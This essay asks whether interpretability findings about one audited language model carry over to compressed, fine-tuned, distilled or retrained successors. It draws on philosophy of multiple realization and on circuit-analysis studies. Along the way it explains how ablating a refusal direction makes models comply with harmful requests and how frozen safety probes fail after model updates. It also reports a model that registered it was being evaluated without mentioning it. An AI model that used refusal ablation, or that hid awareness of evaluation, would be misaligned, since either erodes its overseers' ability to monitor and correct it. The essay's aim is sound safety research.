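# Whether interpretability safety findings about one AI model hold for another that behaves the same way

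## What an interpretability finding says, and about which model

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Most current work concerns language models, the networks behind chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT. Much of this work is for safety, with researchers looking inside a model to find out why it refuses a dangerous request or whether its answers hide something. An interpretability finding is a claim about a model based on examining its internal computation, not only its outputs. "The model refuses when one particular quantity inside it is high" is an interpretability finding, but "The model refuses 98 of these 100 requests" is not, because anyone can check it by sending the requests and counting the refusals.

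A model's outputs alone are weak evidence of how it produced them. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of tests of whether a system can work out what other people believe. A person who passes presumably reasons about beliefs, but a language model could pass by interpolating between similar passages in its training text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, gives a more practical reason not to rely on outputs alone. Lindsey fears that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

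Each finding, however, comes from one model. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used a tool that turns a model's internal numbers into sentences. With it, they found cases where the model registered that it was being evaluated but did not mention it (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). By December 2026, Lindsey was writing about Mythos 5.2. Developers also shrink and retrain existing models. The question is which findings about an audited model still hold for a later model that behaves the same way, and how anyone could tell without repeating the whole audit.

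### The parts inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The numbers it computes while processing a particular text are called activations. The activations for "bank" differ between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. Training sets the model's weights, which are numbers that stay the same from one text to the next.

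The residual stream is a list of activations that starts as a token's initial numbers, and each layer of the network adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers pass information to one another through it. In "The capital of France is", one layer might add the information that the text concerns France, and a later layer might read that and add information that makes "Paris" a more likely next word. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

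In a toy model, the activation at some layer might have only two entries, and be (3, 1) after any harmful request and (−3, 1) after any harmless one. Harmfulness then varies along the horizontal axis. A direction is a line like this in the space of activations, along which a concept or behavior varies. In real models, a direction rarely lines up with a single entry. Researchers often find one by taking the average activation over a few dozen harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless prompts. In the toy model, this gives (6, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling to length one.

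A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. In the toy model, a probe could read the first number and raise an alarm whenever that number is above zero. A frozen probe is one that nobody retrains after the model changes. A probe's success shows only that the information is present. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where a good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples even though the pond makes no use of it.

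A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to write each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. An activation from a contract in French might be written as a feature for French plus a feature for legal language, with nearly all the others at zero.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular computation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that together continue a repeated pattern. After "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", this circuit makes "sat" more likely as the next word.

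Researchers have to intervene on a model to learn whether it uses the information a probe can read. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the field's methods into those that observe and those that intervene. Ablation is an intervention that removes something. To ablate a direction *r* of length one, a researcher replaces the activation *x* with *x* − (*x*·*r*)*r*, which sets the part of *x* along *r* to zero. In the toy model, (3, 1) and (−3, 1) both become (0, 1), so later layers process the two kinds of request identically. Steering adds a multiple of *r*, replacing *x* with *x* + α*r*, where α sets the strength. With α = 6, the activation for a harmless request, (−3, 1), becomes (3, 1), and the toy model refuses the request.

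In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested chat models by erasing a direction in their activations and by adding it. The models answered harmful requests when the direction was erased and refused harmless ones, such as a question about the benefits of yoga, when it was added. A related test, activation patching, copies part of the activations from one run into another. If a researcher copies a component's activations from a run on "The capital of France is" into a run on "The capital of Germany is" and the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, that component carries information the model uses.

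### Model A and its four successors

Suppose a company has built a chat model, A, and has paid auditors to look inside it. They report two findings.

One is a presence finding that a single direction, *r*, at a middle layer mediates A's refusal of harmful requests. Ablating *r* makes A comply with requests it used to refuse, and steering along *r* makes it refuse harmless ones. The company uses a probe on *r* as an alarm for harmful requests.

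The other, an absence finding, is that A contains no circuit for deception, meaning no mechanism that makes A output a false answer in place of one it represents as true. Barez and colleagues say that showing a capability is absent calls for internal evidence, because behavioral tests can only confirm that a capability is present.

A successor is a model that derives from an audited one or replaces it. A has four, and all of them pass the behavioral tests that A passed:

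- C is a compressed copy of A. Compression makes a model cheaper to run, and a common form of it, quantization, stores each weight with fewer digits, for example in 4 bits in place of 16. The aim is to keep the input-output function, so that C gives nearly the output A would give to any input.
- F is a fine-tuned version: A after some further training, in this case on a firm's customer-service conversations. Its weights start from A's and move. In LoRA, a cheap variant, the original weights stay fixed and training adjusts only small matrices added to them.
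- D is a distilled model, a new and smaller network that the company trains to reproduce A's answers. Distillation copies outputs, on whatever prompts the company uses for the copying. D's activations may be shorter lists than A's, in which case *r* does not even fit into it.
- S is the company's next model, which it trains separately from scratch. S shares at most the training data and the design with A, and nothing in its training pushes it to match A.

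*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) contrasts C with F on the grounds that quantization has to preserve the input-output function and fine-tuning does not, so even a small fine-tuning update can rotate a model's internal coordinates. Successors inherit less of A as the list goes from C to S, and they also inherit different things. F keeps A's starting weights but may produce different outputs, while D has to keep only A's outputs. If mechanisms depend mostly on where training started, findings about A are more likely to hold for F than for D. If mechanisms depend mostly on what behavior training rewarded, the findings may hold equally well for D.

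### Claim, tool, method and assurance

Someone who asks whether the presence finding carries over from A to F could mean any of four things.

The claim is the general statement, "refusal runs through one direction". The tool is what the auditors kept, either the direction *r*, which is a specific list of numbers, or the probe that reads it. The method is the procedure for finding *r*, which here means averaging, subtracting and then testing the result by ablation and steering. The assurance is the conclusion that the model is safe in some respect, for example that harmful requests will set off the alarm. The absence finding has the same four parts, but the only tools to reuse are those used in the search, because there is no direction or circuit to keep.

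Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that each had a single refusal direction of its own. The claim held and the method worked for all 13, but each model needed its own tool. Some tools depend even more closely on the model they are used on. The one that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on Claude Opus 4.6 consists of two additional networks, both of which start as copies of that model.

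Even for a single model, the claim needs to specify which refusals it covers. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sorted refusals into eleven groups, including refusals of hateful content, of requests beyond the model's abilities and of questions too incomplete to answer, and computed a direction for each. In Gemma-2-9B, these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Steering along any of them nevertheless had almost the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The directions did differ under ablation. When the safety direction was removed, refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the prompts in the groups unrelated to safety.

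The claim that "refusal runs through one direction" is therefore roughly correct for steering and for safety refusals under ablation, but wrong for refusals in general. An auditor extending the claim from A to a successor has to specify which refusals it covers and which intervention supports it, so that others know what to check in the successor.

An assurance can fail while the tool still seems to work. An alarm goes off when a score passes a threshold, which operators set on the old model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports model updates after which refitting a probe barely changed how well it ranked cases, but the frozen threshold missed its target false-alarm rate. If a company had promised its customers one false alarm in a hundred requests, that promise would no longer hold, even though the probe still ranked requests correctly.

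### A probe that fails while its signal survives

Elhage and colleagues point out a property of the residual stream that makes the separation exact. No axis of the stream has a special status, so one can rotate the entire stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model's behavior stays the same. Suppose a layer reads the stream *h* through a matrix *W*. Rotate the stream by *R*, so that *h* becomes *Rh*, and replace *W* by *WR*ᵀ. The layer then receives *WR*ᵀ*Rh*, which equals *Wh*, because a rotation followed by its reverse changes nothing. (Real models also rescale the stream between layers. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their analysis, since most of it can merge into the neighboring weights.)

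If we rotate the toy model by a quarter turn, it still refuses exactly the same requests, but the activation for harmful requests moves from (3, 1) to (−1, 3), and the one for harmless requests from (−3, 1) to (−1, −3). The frozen probe still uses the first number, which is now −1 in both cases, so it never fires. Ablating the old direction has no effect on refusal, because it only changes the first number from −1 to 0, and refusal now depends on the second.

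The claim is still true of the turned model, where refusal runs through one direction. The method still works, since averaging and subtracting gives the new direction, (0, 6), but the tool is useless. Only part of the assurance holds. Any conclusion about which requests the model refuses is still true because the outputs are identical, but the conclusion that harmful requests will set off the alarm is now false.

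Ordinary fine-tuning can change a model in a way similar to the quarter turn in the toy model. Duan trained probes on two open models, froze the probes, and then fine-tuned the models. Many of the frozen probes then had a markedly lower AUC, a measure of how well a detector separates two classes (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect). New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUC. Duan could also get the old probes working again by running unlabeled prompts through both versions of a model and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones, which in the toy model would mean reversing the quarter turn. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) repeats part of the experiment and describes the same danger, that an updated model may still encode the safety distinction although the old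 probe no longer detects it reliably.

A signal can also disappear. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), one training objective erased content from a model's activations, and even newly trained probes lost accuracy. In other cases the content had only moved, and a fitted map restored the old probe's performance. An operator who sees only that the old probe has stopped working cannot tell whether the content was erased or moved.

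Duan's retrained probes show that the updated models still carry the information, but not whether they use it as they did before the update. Millière and Buckner use their pond example to warn about this kind of evidence. Whether the use has changed is a causal question, and Duan notes that the study does not explain which internal directions moved. For F, a successful new probe would support the claim that harmfulness is still readable. The auditors made a stronger claim about A, that refusal depends on the direction, and extending that claim to F would require a new ablation.

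### The same behavior from a different mechanism

The turned model goes through the same steps as the original in other coordinates, but a successor can differ from A more deeply. In multiple realization, different systems produce the same behavior or function by different mechanisms. The mechanism that produces a behavior in a given model is that behavior's realizer. For example, a pendulum clock and a quartz watch both show the time. Holding the pendulum stops the clock's hands, but this finding doesn't help with the watch, which has no pendulum.

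Model A refuses using a direction that tracks harmfulness. S might refuse using many small detectors for particular words, such as "bomb" or "poison". The two would behave alike on test prompts full of such words, but the claim would be false of S because no single direction controls its refusals. The method would still return a vector, because averaging and subtracting always produces one, and only the ablation afterwards would show that the vector controls little. The assurance would also fail, because S would comply with a harmful request that contained none of the words.

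People can disagree about how different two mechanisms must be to count as distinct. If a change of coordinates were enough, almost no two networks would share a mechanism, and we couldn't use the idea to distinguish the turned model from the word-matching one. The distinction also matters to an auditor, because a fitted map can repair a tool after a change of coordinates but can't turn a set of word detectors into a representation of harm.

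How often trained networks produce the same behavior through different mechanisms is an empirical question. Researchers hope that similar features and circuits recur across models, a property they call universality. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe it as a possible way to carry knowledge from small models to large ones. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which independently trained models converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which their internal representations converge as well. Barez and colleagues judge the weak version better supported and note that recent studies found the evidence for the strong version fragile. Weak universality would help claims about a model's algorithms transfer to other models, but it would do little for tools that depend on how the model encodes them. For example, S could run its refusals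 through one direction, just as A does, but A's *r* would still not match the direction in S.

The company can easily run the same tests on A and S and show that their behavior matches. But the auditors' findings are about A's realizer, and matching behavior doesn't establish that S has the same one. Looking inside S would settle the question, but it would require the audit that the company hoped to avoid. The remaining evidence is the successor's history: C came from A by rounding, F started from A's weights, D was trained on A's answers, and S was trained on much of the same text as A. Each of these facts rules out some realizers that the successor might otherwise have had, but only experiments on real models can establish how many.

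## The argument that findings about one mechanism say nothing about another

Philosophers of mind have long debated a similar problem. In 1967 Hilary Putnam pointed out that octopuses feel pain as people do, although the two have very different brains, and concluded that pain is not one particular kind of brain state. Many philosophers inferred that psychology could study pain without waiting for neuroscience. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), Jaegwon Kim grants that different physical mechanisms can underlie pain, but concludes that if the mechanisms differ between two species, studying pain in one gives no evidence about pain in the other. By the same reasoning, an audit of A would give a company no evidence about a successor that refuses by a different mechanism.

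### Jade

Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Before anyone knew this, millions of green samples seemed to confirm that jade is green. Kim imagines someone rechecking the records and finding that all the samples were jadeite. The records would still support the claim that jadeite is green, but they would include no nephrite, so the claim that jade is green would no longer be well confirmed.

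A category is projectible when observing some of its members supports predictions about the others. Jadeite is projectible, but Kim argues that jade is not. Jade is more like the coins in someone's pocket. They may all be copper, but finding that four are copper is no reason to expect that the fifth is, so you have to check every coin to establish that they all are.

Kim also argues that absurd results follow if we treat such mixed categories as projectible. The philosopher Ned Block restates this argument with diseases in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (1996). Suppose 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis take ibuprofen and all of them improve. They all also belong to the category "people with arthritis or lupus". If that category were projectible, the results would confirm that ibuprofen helps people with arthritis or lupus, and therefore that it helps people with lupus. But nobody in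 the study had lupus, and the same reasoning would show that ibuprofen helps people with any other disease.

A category that can be described with "or" can still support generalization. Every emerald is either African or non-African, yet African emeralds are good evidence about the rest. Kim's explanation is that emeralds resemble one another in the way that matters, while jadeite and nephrite do not. For minerals, the relevant similarity is in microstructure, which determines and explains properties such as color. For language models, the counterpart would be the mechanism that produces the behavior.

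Kim's argument is only that the audit of A would be no reason to expect that S, like A, refuses through a single direction. S might still do so, just as nephrite is also green in Kim's example.

### From jade to pain

Kim backs up the comparison between jade and pain with a general argument. It has four premises, to which I give short names here because the replies attack different ones:

- Dependence: a creature is in pain only when certain physical conditions hold in it, and regularities about pain hold because of regularities among those conditions. (Kim calls this the Physical Realization Thesis.)
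- Inheritance: each particular pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it. Kim thinks that anyone who denies this has to believe in powers that appear at a higher level by magic.
- Heterogeneity: the states that realize pain in humans, in reptiles and in imaginary Martians have different causal powers.
- Sorting: scientists group things into one kind insofar as those things have similar causal powers.

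If all four are true, pains with the same realizer belong to one kind and pains with different realizers belong to different kinds. Pain in general, like jade, is then not a scientific kind. Suppose experiments on people confirm that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. They do so because of how human brains are wired. Martians are wired differently, so the human results give no reason to expect the same effect in them. Kim allows that someone could still write a psychology covering every species, but it would be a bundle of separate theories, and he warns its users to "be careful, above all, with your inductions".

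The premises of dependence and inheritance are hard to dispute for a neural network. Model A's weights and input determine the probability of every token it can produce, and its refusals have no causal powers beyond those of the arithmetic that produces them. Heterogeneity and sorting are more open to dispute.

### Findings generalize within a structure type

Kim thinks neuroscientists are probably right to draw conclusions about human brains in general from studying a few. Kim calls the principle behind this the Structure-Restricted Correlation Thesis. According to the thesis, any system in a mental state *M*, such as pain, belongs to some structure type *T*, and there is a physical property *P* such that, as a matter of law, systems of type *T* are in *M* exactly when they have *P*. For humans, *P* would be a certain state of the nervous system. Martians would belong to another type, with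 a different *P*.

*P* can cover more than one mechanism. Kim considers a system with two mechanisms for the same state, where *P* is the property of having one or the other active. A model could likewise have two mechanisms for refusing, one for dangerous requests and another for questions too incomplete to answer.

The thesis sets no minimum size for a type. Kim concedes that people's brains might have differed so much that each person was almost a type of their own. The thesis would still be true, but research on human brains would hardly be worth doing, because a result about one person would apply to almost nobody else. Kim considers it a fortunate accident that people's brains are similar enough for this research to be worthwhile. A person might even change type while growing up or after a brain injury, so Kim states the thesis for a system at a particular time.

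For A's presence finding, *M* is refusing a harmful request and *P* is a high activation along *r*. If something like Kim's thesis holds for networks, A belongs to some type in which *M* and *P* occur together, but that type could contain A alone. F is A after some changes, much like the person who has grown up or had an injury, so whether the finding holds for F depends on whether F still belongs to A's type.

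This helps only if someone can show that F belongs to the type without first finding F's refusal mechanism. The philosopher of science Daniel Steel calls this kind of problem the extrapolator's circle.

Kim gives no test for whether two systems belong to the same type, and the obvious candidates for networks don't work. Having the same number and arrangement of layers isn't enough, since A and S could have that in common and still have entirely different weights. But if the weights had to be identical, even the smallest fine-tuning update would create a new type.

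A distinction in the philosopher Ruth Millikan's *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (1999) suggests which differences between mechanisms matter. Two mechanisms may work on different principles, or they may embody the same principle in different ways. Looking closer helps to explain how a mechanism works if the principles differ, but reveals only what it is made of if the principle is the same. Millikan doubts, for instance, that liver function has several realizers merely because some people's livers are larger and have more cells.

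By this standard, the toy model works on the same principle after its quarter turn as before, and a model that refuses by detecting words such as "bomb" works on a different one. But the frozen probe fails on the turned model, so a type narrow enough for the claim to carry over can still be too broad for the probe. The right type therefore depends on which of the two the auditors want to carry over.

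### Can different mechanisms belong to one kind?

The best-known argument for kinds with many realizers, Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974), predates Kim's paper. It uses Gresham's law, the economic rule that people hoard good money when bad money enters circulation. People have paid one another with strings of wampum, with dollar bills and by signing checks. These payments have nothing interesting in common physically, but Fodor argues that this doesn't affect whether the law is true or how well the evidence supports it. If economists introduced a separate kind for every physical form of money, they would no longer have a single law covering all of them.

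Fodor rejects the view, which Kim later defended, that different realizers belong to different kinds. The drawback is that laws covering different realizers have exceptions. Sometimes a realizer fails to have the usual effect, and a lower-level science has to explain why.

The example of Gresham's law supports some generalizations about models better than others. The law describes what people do with money, whatever the money is made of, so its closest parallel is a generalization about behavior, such as "models that refuse to explain how to make a bomb also refuse to explain how to make a poison". Interpretability findings describe how a model does something, and models that behave the same way can differ in how they do it. Still, "refusal runs through one direction" is fairly abstract, and it can be true of two models whose directions consist of quite different numbers, just as Gresham's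 law can be true of both coins and banknotes.

Fodor replied to Kim in 1997 that the existence of sciences like economics shows that very different mechanisms can produce the same reliable regularities, but admitted having no idea why they do. Loewer's *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?* (2009) quotes this reply and objects to the view behind it, that the laws of economics are something over and above physics. Loewer describes an alternative in which physics fixes all the regularities and the other sciences describe the ones that people notice and can study. Whichever view is right, an auditor can't use Fodor's defense to predict whether A and S will converge, because Fodor doesn't explain why different mechanisms ever do.

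Fodor also argued that pain differs from jade because nothing except jadeite and nephrite could be jade, whereas new realizers of pain, perhaps made of silicon, are always possible. Block replies that this helps Kim, because a category open to mechanisms nobody has examined is an even worse basis for predictions. Refusal is open in the same way, since any new training method might produce a new mechanism for it.

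Another objection is to the step from inheritance to Kim's conclusion. Even if each pain has exactly the causal powers of its realizer, it follows only that someone *could* sort pains by their realizers, not that every useful causal classification has to. Astronomers can group orbiting bodies by mass, position and motion while ignoring what they are made of. Programmers treat a variable in a running program as the same variable even when it moves from one memory location to another, or from memory to disk. Kim's own sorting premise requires only *similar* causal powers, and things can be similar in some respects and not in others.

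I think this objection succeeds against the claim that a kind can never have several realizers, but it doesn't help us decide whether a particular category is such a kind. Jade still isn't one, and refusal might not be either.

### What the task forces on any mechanism

Block challenges Kim's assumption of heterogeneity. His Disney Principle holds that the laws of nature limit the ways of making something that fits a given description. Teacups can think and talk in Disney films, but a real teacup doesn't have enough structure for that. Within these limits, evolution, learning and deliberate design push things that do the same job towards the same few solutions. For example, eyes that evolved separately all have to carry light to a sensitive surface without losing the information in it, and only some materials are transparent enough. The realizers of a demanding function may therefore be much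 less varied than Kim supposes.

Block therefore separates two sorts of properties. Some arise because the task and the available materials require them, so we can expect to find them in other things that do the same job. Block's example comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who studied how animals and people that have learned to respond to one stimulus respond to others. The probability of the same response falls roughly exponentially as the new stimulus becomes less like the original. Shepard found this pattern in pigeons looking at colors and in people listening to Morse code, and showed that, under a few simple assumptions, a good engineer would build it into a creature.

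Other properties are peculiar to one mechanism. Some people who have lost a hand feel touches on the missing hand when something touches their cheek, because the brain areas for the hand and the cheek are next to each other. Block agrees with Kim that there is little reason to expect this in a creature whose brain is arranged differently.

On this view, being a kind is a matter of degree and depends on which property someone wants to predict. Block thinks a million green samples of jadeite give *some* reason to expect nephrite to be green, because the two minerals look so alike that people call both jade, and a stone can come to look like that in only a limited number of ways.

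The parts of A's presence finding fall at different points on this scale. We can tell from behavior alone, without an audit, that any model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones must differ internally between the two cases, because otherwise its outputs would be the same. The particular numbers in *r* are a quirk of A, like the position of the hand area next to the cheek area. The claim that refusal runs through *one* direction is harder to place, because the usual design and training of chat models might nearly always produce a single direction, or it might be one solution among many.

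Block warns against settling such questions with a plausible story, because a story for the opposite conclusion can be equally plausible. Evolution might have made pain distracting so that animals attend to their injuries, or it might not have, because someone running from a bear on a sprained ankle does better undistracted. Arguments that training "would favor" a single refusal direction have the same weakness. Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models, which is better evidence, but the jade records are a reason to ask how varied those models were. If all 13 learned to refuse through similar training, the finding is weak evidence about a model that learned in some other way.

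### Kinds with a shared history

Millikan agrees with Kim about jade, and agrees that no single science could cover the psychology of humans, Martians and robots that had nothing to do with one another. Having the same function is not enough to bring things under one science. Fish, penguins, alligators and otters, for example, swim with strikingly similar motions but use quite different bones and muscles.

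Millikan disagrees about what can make the members of a kind alike. For some kinds it is a common inner nature, so a chemist who measures the boiling point of one pure sample of diethyl ether has measured it for all diethyl ether. Members of other kinds are alike because of their history. They were copied from one another or from the same model, or the same environment shaped them, and usually both.

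One of Millikan's examples is a car, the 1969 Plymouth Valiant 100. All Valiants were made from the same plan and materials, with the same or similar machines. If the fenders rust first on one that has stood outdoors, an owner has good reason to expect the same of another. The cars' common origin justifies this expectation, even though no law of physics makes cars rust in that order. Because copying is imperfect, generalizations about such kinds have exceptions, such as Manx cats, which have no tails.

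*The Special Science Dilemma and How Culture Solves It* (Godman 2015) uses this idea against Block's appeal to selection. If natural selection produces several mechanisms for the same function, we can predict that each performs the function, but we knew that when we grouped them together. Useful scientific kinds also support predictions about properties nobody has checked yet. The wings of moths and eagles share a function but evolved separately, so a discovery about a moth's wing is likely to hold for other moths, because of their common descent, and unlikely to hold for eagles.

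Godman adds two limits. First, the expectation weakens when a different mechanism has replaced the original. In the embryos of many four-limbed animals, for example, the spaces between the digits form when the cells there die, but in newts and salamanders they form because the digits grow at a different rate from the tissue around them. The digits have a common ancestry, but Godman argues that changes like this leave fewer other features in common. Second, claims that cover a broader group are less detailed. A biologist can say something about all primates but far more about lemurs.

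Godman makes an exception for culture. In northeastern Brazil, people pass on knowledge of a set of folk illnesses through stories, gestures and healers' instruments. The content survives constant changes in its physical form because learners have to reproduce what they are taught, not the form in which they met it. D's training is similar, since D learns from A's answers and never copies A's weights. If the comparison is right, D's history is a much better basis for predicting its answers than for predicting how it arrives at them.

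### A descendant and a stranger

F's case is closer to the Valiant's. Its weights began as an exact copy of A's, which is a reason to expect it to resemble A even in ways that no behavioral test has measured. Kim could treat this shared history as evidence that the two belong to one structure type. But fine-tuning can weaken that expectation, depending on what it involved. There is no obvious reason why training on customer-service conversations would give F a new refusal mechanism, but training aimed at changing what F refuses would be a much better reason to check again. Even in the first case, the shared history supports applying the claim about A to F more than it supports reusing the tool, since Duan's frozen probes often got worse after ordinary fine-tuning.

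Now suppose S comes from another company, has a different design and training data, and happens to give the same outputs as A. Kim and Millikan would deny that the audit of A supports any prediction about how S refuses. Block would say it supports some predictions, but only about features that the task requires of nearly any mechanism. None of their views would justify using A's probe on S.

Few real models are so completely unrelated. If S and A learned from much the same text, they share part of their history, and Millikan counts a shared environment as a reason for resemblance, though perhaps a weak one here. Millikan says that chairs form a rough historical kind, because people have mostly copied them from earlier chairs and built them for similar bodies. We therefore know roughly what to expect of a chair, although there is no science of chairs.

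If a hundred fine-tuned copies of A all kept its refusal direction, that would therefore be good evidence about the next copy but poor evidence about S, just as a million pieces of jadeite are poor evidence about nephrite. Finding out whether S has the same mechanism as A requires a test of whether two networks run the same algorithm.

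## How to tell whether two models share a mechanism

Researchers can't yet identify a neural network's mechanism as reliably as Kim assumes a mineralogist can tell jadeite from nephrite. Two teams can study the same network and report different mechanisms that both pass the field's usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks so small that they could test huge numbers of explanations one by one.

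### One network, thousands of explanations

Their main example is a network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Many combinations of simpler logical steps compute XOR. One is "at least one input is 1, and not both". Another is "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the other way round". These give the same outputs but different intermediate values, so explaining the network means finding which intermediate values it computes and in which neurons.

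Some researchers first look for a circuit, a part of the network that does the task by itself, and then work out what its neurons do. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible part, deleting the rest of the network each time, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. They then listed the ways of reading each circuit's neurons as logical steps. An average of about 536 readings per circuit fitted the activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

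Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network, using a form of activation patching. Suppose they suspect that a neuron holds the value "at least one input is 1". The algorithm gives 1 for the inputs (1, 0), but it would give 0 if only that value came from a run on (0, 0). So they copy the neuron's activation from a run on (0, 0) into a run on (1, 0) and check whether the network's output also changes to 0. The algorithm passes if its output matches the network's after every such swap. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on their XOR network. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the neurons.

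Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that begins with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that begins with algorithms. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Networks trained to compute several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, which is mildly encouraging because a language model uses the same neurons for many tasks. However, a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

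This problem differs from multiple realization. The XOR network has only one set of weights and performs one computation. The explanations conflict because each simplifies that computation, and the tests don't show which simplification is right.

Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. If ablating *r* stops A from refusing, the auditors have learned how to control A's refusals, even if other explanations exist. But non-uniqueness is a serious problem for anyone comparing two models by comparing their explanations.

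### When "the same circuit" is ambiguous

It is harder to show how far the problem extends to language models, because nobody can list every circuit in one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that, under mild assumptions, one task has several accurate circuits with little overlap. A model's answer depends on a sum of many small contributions, and different sets of them can add up to almost the same total. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports testing every subset of certain groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

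The most detailed evidence comes from Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes trained on the same text, using a copying task in which the model sees a sequence like "A B C D … A B C" and has to produce D. They ran an automated circuit search on sequences of rare, common and intermediate-frequency words, and repeated each search three times with fresh examples. This produced 75 circuits from five models.

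Makou and colleagues found different circuits for rare and common words, but concluded that their search had been picking different samples from a set of interchangeable circuits. In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency groups had an average overlap of 0.37 (the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one). When they repeated the search within one group, the overlap was still only 0.39. Connections found for only one group also helped almost as much with the other groups. In every model but the smallest, the connections that most groups had in common recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. To check that their method could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two different rules depending on a cue. In those models, the circuits differed in what they did as well as in their connections.

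If auditors run a circuit search on A and on F and get two different lists of connections, they need to know how much the lists differ when they run the search twice on A before they can treat the difference as evidence of two mechanisms. They can also test A's circuit inside F, because fine-tuning doesn't change the network's layout, so every connection in A has a counterpart in F. They can't do this with D or S if those models have a different layout from A's.

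A circuit search can also make separate mechanisms look like one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes searches on mixtures of two tasks that a model handles by different mechanisms. The searches returned a single circuit containing both mechanisms, and it reproduced the model's behavior about as well as separate circuits did. Two models could therefore appear to share "the refusal circuit" when one has two mechanisms for refusing and the other has only one.

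### Five ways for mechanisms to correspond

Specifying how two mechanisms are supposed to match removes some of the ambiguity. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five respects in which mechanisms can match. Most of them apply to the pair of attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, such as "the cat sat". The later head, called an induction head, finds the earlier occurrence and copies what followed it.

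- Functional: both models have heads that do this job, wherever they are.
- Positional: the heads are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth, such as halfway through the network.
- Developmental: the heads appear at the same point in training, for example after the model has read about two billion tokens.
- Relational: the heads work with the same kinds of partners. An induction head depends on another head that attends to the previous token.
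- Configurational: the mechanisms have the same geometry. For refusal, an example would be that the directions for different kinds of refusal form the same angles with one another in both models.

Trott regards a functional match as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the other four as further evidence. A positional match can't be exact, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Even if two models have the same design and training data, head 1 of layer 3 need not do the same job in both.

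The claim that a single direction mediates refusal holds for a successor model as long as the two models' mechanisms match functionally. A probe trained on the original model and reused without retraining works on the successor only if the mechanisms also match in position and the two models represent them in the same coordinates.

Trott tested two of the five on heads that attend to the previous token. The test used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs per size, each with a different random seed. At 16 points in training, Trott gave each model sentences from ten English stories and measured the share of each head's attention that went to the token just before the current one.

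Strong previous-token heads appeared at about the same time in all four model sizes, after roughly a thousand training steps, or about two billion tokens. Trott plotted the strongest head's score over training for each run and correlated the curves. The average correlation was 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. The larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and ended up with stronger ones. The heads' positions were much less consistent. Even among runs of the smallest model, the heads sometimes formed in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4, and across sizes there was little consistency beyond a slight preference for the middle layers.

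Trott deliberately chose an easy case. All 36 training runs used the same text and nearly the same design, and almost any language model benefits from keeping track of the previous token. In Block's terms, the task may all but require attention heads that do this, but nobody has shown the same for a refusal mechanism. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not whether the models use the information, so the results are better evidence about where the heads are than about what they do. If such a simple head moves between layers when only the random seed changes, there is little reason to expect A's refusal direction to be in the same layer of S.

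### Comparing two families of variants

One way to establish a functional match is to work out each model's algorithm and compare them, but that means auditing both models. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) address the narrower question of whether two models carry out the same high-level algorithm on a task, whatever that algorithm is. They call this relation interpretive equivalence.

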